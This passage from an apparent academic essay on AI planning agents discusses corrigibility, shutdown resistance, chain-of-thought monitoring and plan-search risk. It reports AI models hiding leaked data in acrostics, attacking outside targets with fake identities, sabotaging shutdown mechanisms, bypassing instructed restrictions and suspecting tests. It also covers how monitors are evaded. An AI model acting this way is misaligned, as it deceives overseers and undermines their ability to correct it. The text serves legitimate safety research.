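The measure does not reflect what the actions do. Replacing "email the report to the client" with "email the report to a newspaper" gives a distance of 2, and so does replacing one bus with another. Doing the same ten actions in a different order gives a distance of zero, even though it matters a lot whether an agent backs up its files before or after deleting them.

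### Plans in plain language

An observer can use a plan as a forecast only if she can read it. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that *language agents*, which are language-model agents that store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences, are safer than other kinds of AI because people can read those sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each character writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day persuading people to vote for him.

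Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we can find out what an agent is trying to do by reading its stored sentences, because those sentences guide the model's choice of action. The neural network that writes the plans is very hard to interpret, but so is a brain, and people predict each other's actions from their reasons without looking at neurons. A person, or a less capable AI system, could search the stored plans for dangerous ones and stop the agents that had them before they acted.

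To illustrate the possible benefit, they start from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates of the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, given that someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. They then reduce these estimates by a large or a modest amount. Each row of the table assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
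|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| People permanently lose power as a result | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The size of the reductions is an assumption, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say they find it hard to give precise probabilities. Readable plans account for only part of the fall. The figures in the first two rows fall mainly because people can give language agents goals and limits in plain language. If only the figure in the third row fell, the total would be about 1% with the large reduction and about 5% with the modest one.

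The language model inside the agent might have goals of its own and write innocent-looking plans that serve them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the model doesn't know that its outputs control an agent. They add that the model would have to save any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it, because its weights don't change while the agent is running.

The first reply is out of date, since developers now train models to use tools and act as agents. The second was never very strong, because a model with a stable hidden goal could work out its next step afresh each time without saving anything, much as Pengi made four orderly moves without representing them as a sequence.

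The argument also assumes that the agent follows its stored plan, but Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart from the plans they declare. A model can also leave out its real reasons for a plan. Miles Turpin and colleagues found that a bias in the question sometimes led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to argue for an answer without mentioning the bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very worried, partly because they couldn't reproduce this result with GPT-4.

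### What written reasoning reveals

More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of Astra, a language model the company released that September. Like other reasoning models, Astra can write out a *chain of thought* before it acts. In the tests, a second model, the monitor, received Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. It then answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task.

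Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, so written reasoning is still useful evidence. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap narrowed when the two models wrote similar amounts, though not in every test. In one set of health questions, an added piece of information shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like a justification independent of that information. This resembles the effect that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini couldn't find in GPT-4.

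Astra's actions were easier to interpret than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but not always because it was more open. In one test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding the leak. GPT-5.6 Sol hid the figures in places such as acrostics and image captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal useful reasoning inside unrelated text, so Astra may be able to hide its reasoning only on tasks that it can do without writing anything down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long those tasks can be by telling Astra to answer at once, without reasoning. It estimated that Astra would succeed half the time when the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, is about 15 to 40 minutes, compared to 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. *Think Fast* (2026), which introduced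 the set of tasks, had predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

The estimate is very uncertain. Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 sets of questions, so the testers had to add ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assume it would fail them all. On the sets that gave a usable figure by themselves, the median was 2 to 3 minutes, but these exclude the ones Astra found easiest. The tasks include puzzles, exam questions and short programming problems, so success on them doesn't show that a model can silently plan a long project. In discussion of the results, one reader argued that a few minutes of thought is enough to look for harmless-looking ways to escape, while another doubted that even an hour would be enough to evade good monitoring.

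These tests didn't examine stored plans, which can still guide an agent whose reasoning reveals little. But the more a model can work out without writing, the less its stored plan has to contain. Paglieri and colleagues saw this to a small degree when their agent wrote shorter plans and scored about as well.

### Gaps and sudden changes

Even if an agent follows its plan faithfully, the plan may leave out what an observer most needs to know. Ruth's intention to go to the coast can survive almost any change in fares, but her friend can't tell from it where to wait. An agent has to revise a plan less often when it specifies less, but observers can also predict less from it. A plan can therefore look very stable while the agent keeps changing how to carry it out.

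The details a plan leaves out can be the dangerous ones. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In some runs, Astra attacked software projects outside the challenge. It created fake identities and made useful contributions to win the developers' trust, so that they would accept malicious code. Nobody could have predicted this from a plan whose only step was "solve the challenge".

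Astra's reasoning was not a reliable guide here either. In a group of runs likely to produce such behaviour, it always considered what the challenge allowed but still often exceeded those limits. Clearer instructions made much more difference. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An observer may therefore learn more from the limits on an agent than from its plan, if the agent has a good record of respecting such limits.

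Reconsideration can also make a planner change abruptly. Suppose that over two weeks the hotel becomes slightly more expensive, the forecast slightly worse and Ruth's work slightly busier. None of this makes her reconsider. Then her train is cancelled, she thinks about the whole trip again, and all three changes count against it at once. She stays at home, and her friend had no warning because her behaviour had been steady for two weeks. A maximizer might have wavered earlier, which would at least have shown that the decision was close.

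A designer can limit such surprises by having the agent reconsider only the part of the plan that has failed. Ruth would then look for another way to travel without reconsidering whether to go. This makes her easier to predict, but she may take a trip she would have been better off cancelling.

### Predictable or harmless

Predicting a harmful agent's actions is useful only if someone can act on the prediction. An agent that openly plans to delete a company's records and never reconsiders is easy to predict, but people may still be unable to stop it.

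An agent that reliably does what people ask may also be more useful to criminals. The philosopher Yum raises this objection to language agents and argues that aligning AI systems is likely to make people less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of his concerns, but replies that the original paper was about catastrophes in which people lose control of AI. It did not claim that language agents would reduce deliberate misuse.

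Astra may be the opposite case, a model that is harder to read but does less harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended on reading Astra's reasoning, some of that difference might reflect undetected misbehaviour.

This is a less likely explanation for a result from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared to 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo found that Astra often wrote that it was being tested, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is, since Astra may behave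 worse when it doesn't suspect a test.

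## Do settled intentions make an AI system easier or harder to correct?

Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets the people responsible for it stop, correct or change it, and doesn't work against them. Keeping to plans could make a system more or less corrigible, depending on which plans it keeps and what can make it give them up.

### Why a maximizer may resist

Suppose the delivery robot is a continuous maximizer, and finishing its round is worth 10 units to it. The building manager tells it to stop. If it obeys, it gets 0 units. If it stays out of her reach and finishes the round, it gets 9, because the extra battery it uses is worth 1. The robot therefore has a reason to resist even if it doesn't value its own survival.

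If resistance succeeds with probability r, its expected value is 10r − 1 units, so the robot should resist whenever its chance of success is above 10%. It may also act before anyone asks it to stop. If it estimates a 30% chance that the manager will stop it, its expected loss is 3 units, so giving up 1 unit to avoid her is worthwhile.

The designer could reward the robot for stopping, but the reward would have to be between 9 and 11. Below 9, the robot still does better by resisting. Above 11, it does better by provoking the manager into stopping it, if that also uses up 1 unit. If resisting and provoking each used up only 0.1 units, the reward would have to be between 9.9 and 10.1. It would also have to change with the value of the round, because a robot that gets 10 for stopping will resist again when its round is worth 15. Similarly, Thornley describes two theorems showing that, under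 conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down.

A maximizer with the manager's goals would do better, because her request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose finishing the round is worth 10 if she is mistaken and −20 if she is right, and let q be the chance that she is right. Resisting is then worth 9 − 30q, so the robot stops when q is above 30%. But the robot still makes the decision, so it will ignore her whenever it is confident that she is wrong, even if that confidence is misplaced.

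### A policy of deference

A planning agent could instead have a policy of stopping whenever the manager tells it to. Its filter then discards any plan to avoid her, so the robot never compares 9 with 0. The result is the same whether the round is worth 10 units or 10,000, so the designer doesn't have to find the right reward.

Bratman's theory gives this policy little support. When the manager tells the robot to stop, resisting is better by the robot's own values and it wouldn't regret resisting, so the robot is in much the same position as the man with the toxin. It may benefit from having the policy if the manager will only use a robot that stops on request, but it gains nothing by obeying when the time comes.

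A designer can build the policy in anyway, but she would have to make it firmer than an ordinary plan. The robot's filter override reopened its plan for any option worth over 2 points more, and resisting is worth 9 points more than stopping. The override, which lets the robot take good opportunities, would therefore reopen the policy too unless the designer exempted it.

Specifying what the policy forbids is also hard. Thornley points out that what counts as resisting shutdown depends partly on what people prefer. An agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them. A filter that only looks for overlaps in time and place can't distinguish these cases. A policy that applies only after a request would also leave the robot free to prevent requests from reaching it. Thornley mentions a broader definition of corrigibility, under which the agent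 must also accept modifications, repair its safety measures, and continue to do both as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

### How a plan can get in the way

If the robot intends to make its delivery but has no policy of deference, the stability of that intention favors the delivery over stopping. Stopping is incompatible with the plan and earns no points, so the filter discards that option and the robot continues up the ramp. Rao and Georgeff's single-minded robot also continued after the sender cancelled, because delivery was still possible.

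Means-end reasoning can make the robot even harder to correct. A good planner looks for another way up when the ramp is closed, even if the manager closed it to stop the robot. Coherence between means and ends has a similar effect. If the robot intends to deliver a parcel at 9:30 and believes it must still be running then, it has to intend to keep running or give up the delivery. So it can come to aim at staying switched on without maximizing anything.

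The planner may still be less of a problem than the maximizer. Once the planner has made its only delivery, it has no plan left to protect, whereas the maximizer has a reason to keep running as long as it could gain anything more.

### Where the stop request goes

The outcome depends on which part of the robot handles the request. The table again assumes that resisting is worth 9 to the robot and stopping is worth 0.

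| How the robot handles a stop request | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighs stopping against all its other options | It resists |
| Filters out stopping because it conflicts with the plan | It carries on with the delivery |
| Reopens the plan, then weighs all its options | It reconsiders, then resists |
| Ends the plan without weighing anything | It stops |

If the robot reopens its plan but then makes the same calculation as a maximizer, the designer also has to exclude resistance from its options or let the manager decide what happens next. Ending the plan automatically works better, but only if the request reaches the robot. A robot that foresees the request may treat it as a threat to the delivery and plan to avoid receiving it, so it also needs a policy against such plans.

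Three things therefore affect how easily people can correct a planning agent: what it intends, how hard that intention is to reopen, and who can reopen it. Calling an agent "stable" describes only the second. Suppose two robots are equally persistent when the lift breaks down, but one lets anyone in the building cancel a delivery and the other lets only the manager do so. The manager can stop either robot, but a thief can stop only the first.

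The robot's policy of deferring to its manager needs different rules for reconsideration from its plan to make the delivery. The robot should not be able to reconsider the policy by its own reasoning, however good its argument seems. But if the designer has named the wrong person as manager, somebody else must be able to change the policy.

### Changing what the agent wants

A policy of deference does not change how much the robot values its round. Researchers have also proposed changing what an agent values, so that it has less reason to resist correction.

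One proposal is to give the agent preferences about what happens along the way as well as about the final outcome. The agent would judge each plan by how well it achieves the task and how well it fits the idea that people remain in control. It would give a lower rating to a plan to take control now and return it later, which an agent that cared only whether people were *eventually* in control could accept. It would do the same for a plan to rewrite itself so that it no longer cared about human control. These preferences give it a reason to remain corrigible, which a bare policy doesn't provide.

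But the robot has to combine the two judgements somehow. If it adds them and losing human control counts for −5, resisting the manager is still worth 9 − 5 = 4, so it resists. A policy of deference rules out this trade-off. The proposal also depends on the agent learning a concept of human control that remains accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility an agent's only basic aim. The agent aims to help a designated person, its *principal*, understand, guide and correct it. If it makes deliveries, it does so only because the principal has asked, so it has no separate goal that a stop request could conflict with. It preserves itself only so that it can serve the principal, and a shutdown command overrides even that.

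Such an agent would look for its own flaws, report them, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible, whereas an agent that merely defers does nothing until someone gives an order. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the agent finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door, because spoiled food might be hard to replace, and tells its principal in case the door was open for a reason. In another, the principal tells an agent to throw out all the food in a pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure, because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's ability to correct it.

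That example also shows the danger of the proposal, since an agent that won't substitute its own idea of what is good will also carry out a bad principal's orders. Potham and Harms call for certified principals, oversight and technical limits that hold whatever the principal commands. These limits seem sensible, but they have to come from outside the agent's aim, because an agent that enforced them against its principal would have an aim besides corrigibility.

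They suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an agent that is nearly corrigible would help its principal correct the remaining faults. This is still a hypothesis. In an October 2025 interview with Wilbin, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea. He has also withdrawn a mathematical measure of corrigibility he had proposed, after finding that an agent maximizing it could have reason to take over and do enormous harm.

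Thornley proposes that the agent have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), which doesn't require it to care about people's control. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until the agent shuts down. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length, however much better one of them is. Together with some further conditions, POST implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

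Suppose the manager is 90% likely to stop the robot early, and resisting would cut this to 10%.

| | If it stops early | If it finishes the round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't resist | 0 (90% likely) | 10 (10% likely) | 1 |
| Resists | −1 (10% likely) | 9 (90% likely) | 8 |

An ordinary maximizer compares 8 with 1 and resists. A POST agent ignores the percentages and compares the results for each length separately. Resisting leaves it 1 unit worse off whether it stops early or finishes, so it doesn't resist. It wouldn't resist even if it had the wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

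Unlike a policy of deference, POST doesn't require the agent to recognise what counts as resistance. Thornley thinks developers could easily fail to train a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. They might reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Developers also can't check what it has learned, and it might start working against them during training. He expects POST to be easier to instil because it is simpler. The training gives an agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length, and doesn't let it see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and his colleagues found that this worked on some simple agents, which is encouraging, though those agents were much simpler than a language model.

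POST doesn't handle some cases that a good policy of deference would. The agent won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown, but it may avoid shutdown by accident. If the most efficient route takes the robot out of range of the manager's signal, a POST agent has no reason to choose another. It may also resist if the manager wants to change its goal without shutting it down, because the trajectories may then be the same length, and POST allows it to prefer one to the other. Thornley's proposal covers shutdown, not corrigibility in general. It also depends on planning, since he relies on resolute choice to protect the agent from money pumps.

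### Models that kept working

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did this often, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment. The model had to request one problem at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down, which would leave it unable to submit anything. The table shows how often models immediately requested the next problem, except in the last row, which shows how often they complied with an instruction to shut down after submitting their answers. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 500 for each of the other models.

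| Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% | – |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% | – |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including attempts to save work or submit early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. A perfect score over 1,000 runs doesn't rule out occasional failures either, since a model that failed in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of getting one.

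Google DeepMind concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. In the first version, Gemini had a task and a shutdown message, and nothing specified which took priority. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than its own, so a small change in wording can have a large effect.

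In the discussion of these results, a critic rejected unclear instructions as the explanation. Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and this is the reasoning that worries people about more capable systems. An explicit instruction can outweigh this reasoning in one situation, but nobody can write one for every situation. One of the researchers replied that the results could be explained by a model protecting its current task, without it having learned to preserve itself in general. The critic thought a model would come to preserve itself in general just by applying the same reasoning to more tasks.

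The last row of the table supports the researcher's view, since the models did not resist shutdown once they had finished their task. But a model that protects only its task can still be hard to stop, because people most often want to stop a system while it is working. The delivery robot's plan has the same problem, and the remedy was also similar. The models complied when their instructions put shutdown above the task.

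### Who can change the goal

Accepting a new goal is another part of being corrigible. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inherited Goal Drift* that agents which hold firmly to a goal may also be harder to correct. In one test, a model spent 15 steps trading shares for profit. The researchers then changed the goal to low emissions by rewriting the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions from its developer, without announcing the change in a new message. In a separate test, the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user's message immediately asked for low emissions.

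| Model | When the developer's instructions change | When a user contradicts the developer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Adopts the new goal | Keeps to the developer's goal in every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the new goal | Usually follows the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning | Keeps the old goal | Usually follows the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the old goal | Keeps to the developer's goal more often than Gemini or Claude |

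GPT-5.1 was also the most resistant to goal drift in the study, so a model can be both firm and corrigible. It kept its goal under pressure from others but changed it when the developer did. Gemini 2.5 Flash also accepted the developer's change, but it would apparently have accepted one from a user too. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether Claude and Qwen failed to notice the new instructions or kept to the old goal because of what they had already done. Claude usually switched when it could reason at length, which suggests that it may have missed the change without that reasoning. None of these models was ordered to stop, so the study tested correction in a broader sense, not shutdown specifically.

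### Persistence as a hazard

Some models now work for much longer without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company was using internally that July. The model could solve difficult, open-ended problems, but its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed and paused access to the model.

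An agent that gives up early is safer partly because it has fewer opportunities to do something unacceptable. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each obstacle, independent of the others. The chance that it does so at least once is about 1% over 10 obstacles and about 63% over 1,000.

When OpenAI's model met a restriction, it "often kept trying", whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user, according to the company's comments in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model* reports that researchers told the model to post some results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model also posted them publicly on GitHub, after spending over an hour finding a way to do it, because its task instructions called for that.

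A planner needs to distinguish an obstacle from a limit someone has set. A lift that has broken down is a reason to find another way up, but a lift that the manager has locked may be a reason to stop and ask. Both block the plan, so means-end reasoning alone won't distinguish them. The earlier models avoided the problem by returning to the user whenever anything blocked them, which made them less useful but easier to correct.

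OpenAI retrained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can end the session, and gave users better ways to intervene. It then restored limited access. The retraining should help if the model had lost track of its instructions, but it will help less if the model remembered them and gave the task priority, as the critic of the shutdown tests would expect. The monitor can end the session whatever the model's priorities are.

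Correction depends on catching the model in time. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing access and publishing its account, but doubts that monitoring can keep working as models get better at evading it. He thinks the underlying fault is the model's willingness to break restrictions to finish its task, and that correcting each failure separately would leave that willingness in place.

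## Does a powerful plan generator bring back the dangers of maximization?

Ruth thinks of two or three ways to spend her weekend and settles on one. A more capable planning agent might search millions of plans for the one most likely to succeed, and then commit to it no more firmly than Ruth commits to hers. That agent could still be dangerous, because a maximizer chose its plan.

Language-model agents can easily take this form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes systems in which a person supplies an objective, a language model develops a plan, and the rest of the system carries it out automatically. Commitment affects only what happens once the plan exists. If the plan is harmful, an agent that rarely reconsiders is more likely to finish it.

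### Random plans and a paperclip script

Rob Bensinger made a well-known version of this objection in April 2023, in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, and keeping it only if it would achieve something far beyond present technology, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at such a hard task usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could do great damage. It is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources, which people depend on, and removing threats, which could include people.

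Nobody draws plans at random, so Bensinger also has to claim that machine learning will produce plans more like random ones than like those of very clever people. He concedes in a note that neither is a good approximation. He argues that people's plans are usually safe because they are weak or because they come from human brains, and he expects neither to be true of plans made by future AI.

In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the researcher Quintin Pope objects that any way of generating plans is random sampling from some distribution, so the argument needs a stronger claim about which distribution. He adds that training on human text makes a network's tendencies at least somewhat human. Another critic doubts that even random plans would be dangerous, because a plan to take over the world may be longer than a harmless plan for the same task, and the sampling gives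 shorter plans more weight.

Turner, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that the world determines how much less likely the safe plans are to succeed, but whether an AI accepts that lower chance depends on how it chooses. A commenter replies by comparing this to closing a door between two containers of gas. The person closing it will almost never trap a large excess of particles on one side, because so few arrangements have one. A device that tracked every particle could manage it, but the rarity of such arrangements still explains why ordinary people fail. The commenter leaves open whether the analogy holds for AI.

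Turner seems right that facts about plans alone can't settle the question. GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets far less often when its instructions were clearer, so the same model can produce very different plans for the same task. But Turner leaves open the weaker claim that optimizing hard for success tends to select dangerous plans.

An earlier essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, tells a story about a language model with no goals of its own and no memory between answers. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. This program is a simple agent, and the model wrote it only because it was a good answer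 to the question.

The user in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac imagines that running it might have led to a crash, some unwanted purchases, or a system that improved itself until it killed everyone. A critic in the discussion of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* calls this an intuition presented as an argument, and denies that an AI's power to optimize is independent of whether it is an agent. The criticism is fair, since the story makes the worst outcome conceivable without showing that it is likely. But in the story, a person had to decide whether to run the code, which was a safeguard. Agents such as SWE-agent now run the commands their models write, so a designer who wants that safeguard has to add it.

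### The best of many plans

Suppose the delivery robot's plan generator draws plans independently at random. One plan in 10,000 is harmful, passes the robot's filter, and scores higher than every harmless plan. For example, the robot might wedge the lift open on the ground floor before it collects a parcel, so that the lift is always ready but nobody else can use it. The robot compares *n* plans and adopts the best, so it adopts a harmful plan whenever its sample contains one:

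```
chance of adopting a harmful plan = 1 − 0.9999^n
```

The second column of the table gives the results. The other two columns change the assumption about scores.

| Plans compared | Harmful plans beat every harmless one | Harmful plans score like any others | 1 plan in 100 is harmless and beats every harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.37% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.0004% |
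| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | practically zero |

The danger in the second column depends on harmful plans having the highest scores. If harmfulness is unrelated to a plan's score, searching more doesn't raise the risk. If some harmless plans score even higher than the harmful ones, a large search is safer than a small one, because it almost always finds one of those harmless plans.

Harmful plans might score highest because the harm is useful, as it is when the robot wedges the lift. Bensinger thinks this is generally true of hard tasks, since resources and power help with almost anything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes it in a form strong enough to show that AI will disempower humanity. But a harmful plan could score highest for the robot if its score ignores just one useful harm, which is a much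 weaker condition.

Harmful plans might also score highest because the scoring is wrong. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used an imperfect scoring model to choose among many answers from a language model. A larger model, standing in for people, judged the quality of the chosen answer. As the researchers sampled more answers, that quality first rose and then fell. The result shows how a long search can find a scorer's mistakes, although the experiment produced worse answers rather than dangerous plans.

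The calculation also assumes independent draws. A language model that writes 10,000 variations on the same five plans has searched much less than one that makes 10,000 independent draws. Pollock's argument that there is no best plan to find doesn't remove the danger, because the robot only needs to find the best of the plans it has generated.

### Why a filter doesn't catch the harm

Wedging the lift doesn't conflict with anything the robot already intends, so the plan passes the filter. Such a filter rejects plans that conflict with existing ones, but not harmful plans that are compatible with them.

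A filter can even raise the risk. Suppose it discards half of the harmless plans but none of the harmful ones, and the generator keeps going until 10,000 plans have passed. The share of harmful plans then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000, and the chance of adopting one rises from 63% to 86%.

If the designer gave the robot a policy of never obstructing the lift, the robot might set off the fire alarm to clear the corridors instead. Each new policy blocks only a harm that somebody has thought of, and a large search can find others. A policy of stopping on request helps only if someone notices the harm in time.

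*Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* argues that building AI without means-end reasoning is implausible, because much of what makes such reasoning dangerous also makes it useful. It instead discusses narrower limits on how far ahead an AI looks, what resources it can use, or what it reasons about. For example, a coffee-making AI might reason only about the kitchen, and so never make plans about the global supply chain. Such limits reduce how much harm a plan can do, but a robot that reasons only about one building can still block that building's lift.

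### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing robot adopts the first plan that scores above some threshold.

Suppose one plan in ten is above the threshold, including all the harmful ones. The first such plan has a 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.1% chance of being harmful, however many plans the generator could have produced. By accepting it, the robot gives up whatever a better plan would have gained. If the designer raises the threshold to get better plans, so that only one in 1,000 qualifies but all the harmful ones still do, the chance of harm rises to 10%.

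These figures depend on the order in which plans arrive. The highest-scoring plan also counts as good enough, so a satisficer will adopt it if the generator produces it first. The threshold can also be stricter than it looks. If a robot has to be 99.99% sure of delivering on time, it may have only drastic plans that qualify. Turner's theorems on power-seeking cover some satisficers as well as maximizers.

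### Sampling from the top tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed *quantilizers* in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a source of plans that the designer considers fairly safe, such as the plans people would write for the task. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their probabilities in the base distribution.

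If the base distribution gives a plan the probability B(plan), the quantilizer picks it with a probability of B(plan)/*q* if it is in the top fraction, and zero otherwise. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. So for any harm that can't be negative:

```
expected harm = sum of (chance of picking the plan × its harm)
              ≤ sum of (B(plan) / q × its harm)
              = expected harm under the base distribution / q
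```

With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer raises expected harm at most tenfold. This holds even if all the harmful plans have the highest scores and nobody knows which plans they are. In the robot's case, the chance of harm rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. A satisficer that draws plans at random until one falls in the top tenth is a quantilizer, so the same figure applies to it.

Comparing a small number of plans gives a similar guarantee. The robot can adopt a plan only if it has drawn it, so picking the best of ten makes no plan more than ten times as likely to be adopted as it would be if the robot drew only one. Picking the best plan is therefore risky only when the robot chooses from a very large number.

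The bound limits harm well only if harmful plans are rare in the base distribution. If one in ten of the plans people would write were harmful, a tenfold increase could make harm certain. A language model trained on human text is a natural source of human-like plans, but further training to earn reward may make its plans less human-like. Small risks also accumulate over many deliveries, as they do over many obstacles. Over 1,000 deliveries, the quantilizer raises the chance of at least one harmful plan from about 10% to about 63%.

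A quantilizer also rarely selects plans that people would almost never think of. To restrict the choice to the best thousandth of plans, the designer must set *q* to 0.001, which allows a thousandfold increase in expected harm. This is a serious limitation if the system is meant to solve problems that people can't.

In 2019, Ryan Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments with flawed reward functions. Quantilization did better than either imitating demonstrations or fully optimizing the flawed reward. But he found that its advantage depends on the kind of flaw. When the reward underestimates how good the results are, imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee.

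### Searching for what the evaluator likes

Some designs have one component that proposes plans and another that grades them. Turner argues against building the proposer so that its goal is to get the highest possible grade. If the grader is supposed to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, this proposer aims at high estimates rather than at diamonds, and a plan that exploits the grader's errors serves that aim as well as one that would produce many diamonds.

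Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work with a child who wants to work hard. The first has a reason to mislead his mother if that is easier than working. The second may misjudge what counts as hard work, but he has no reason to seek out his own mistakes. Turner is about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that is secure against a proposer of comparable intelligence.

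He isn't objecting to grading plans. A person can think of a few plans, judge which seems best and carry it out without trying to find the plan that would impress her most. This is close to how Bratman's agent deliberates. He also isn't objecting to using grades as rewards in training, since an agent trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal.

But someone still has to give the agent the right values. A child might learn to value *challenging* work instead, and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Considering only three plans doesn't make an agent safe either, since something selected those three. Turner replies that values needn't be perfect if the agent isn't searching for their flaws. This is plausible for small errors, but less reassuring if the agent values the wrong thing and plans well, because it will then pursue that thing effectively. His proposal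 gives up the plans that only an exhaustive search would find, and it depends on a way of instilling values that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

### Separate proposers, judges and choosers

Eric Drexler proposes dividing the work among several AI systems. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2019) sketches a version of his earlier proposal, Comprehensive AI Services. One system spends an hour producing a plan, and another spends an hour on the next step and leaves instructions for the next system. Each can pursue a goal within its hour, but neither optimizes over the long term. In Drexler's 2023 proposal for *open agencies*, several AI systems propose plans and others criticise them. People choose between the plans, and further systems carry out limited tasks while others monitor the results.

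Suppose critics catch 90% of the harmful plans before the robot compares scores. Then one plan in 100,000 is harmful and undetected, and the chance that the robot adopts such a plan from 10,000 candidates falls from 63% to about 10%. A second group of critics that caught 90% of the rest would reduce the chance to about 1%, but it won't help if it misses the same plans as the first group. If the proposers search for plans that get past the critics, the problem Turner describes returns.

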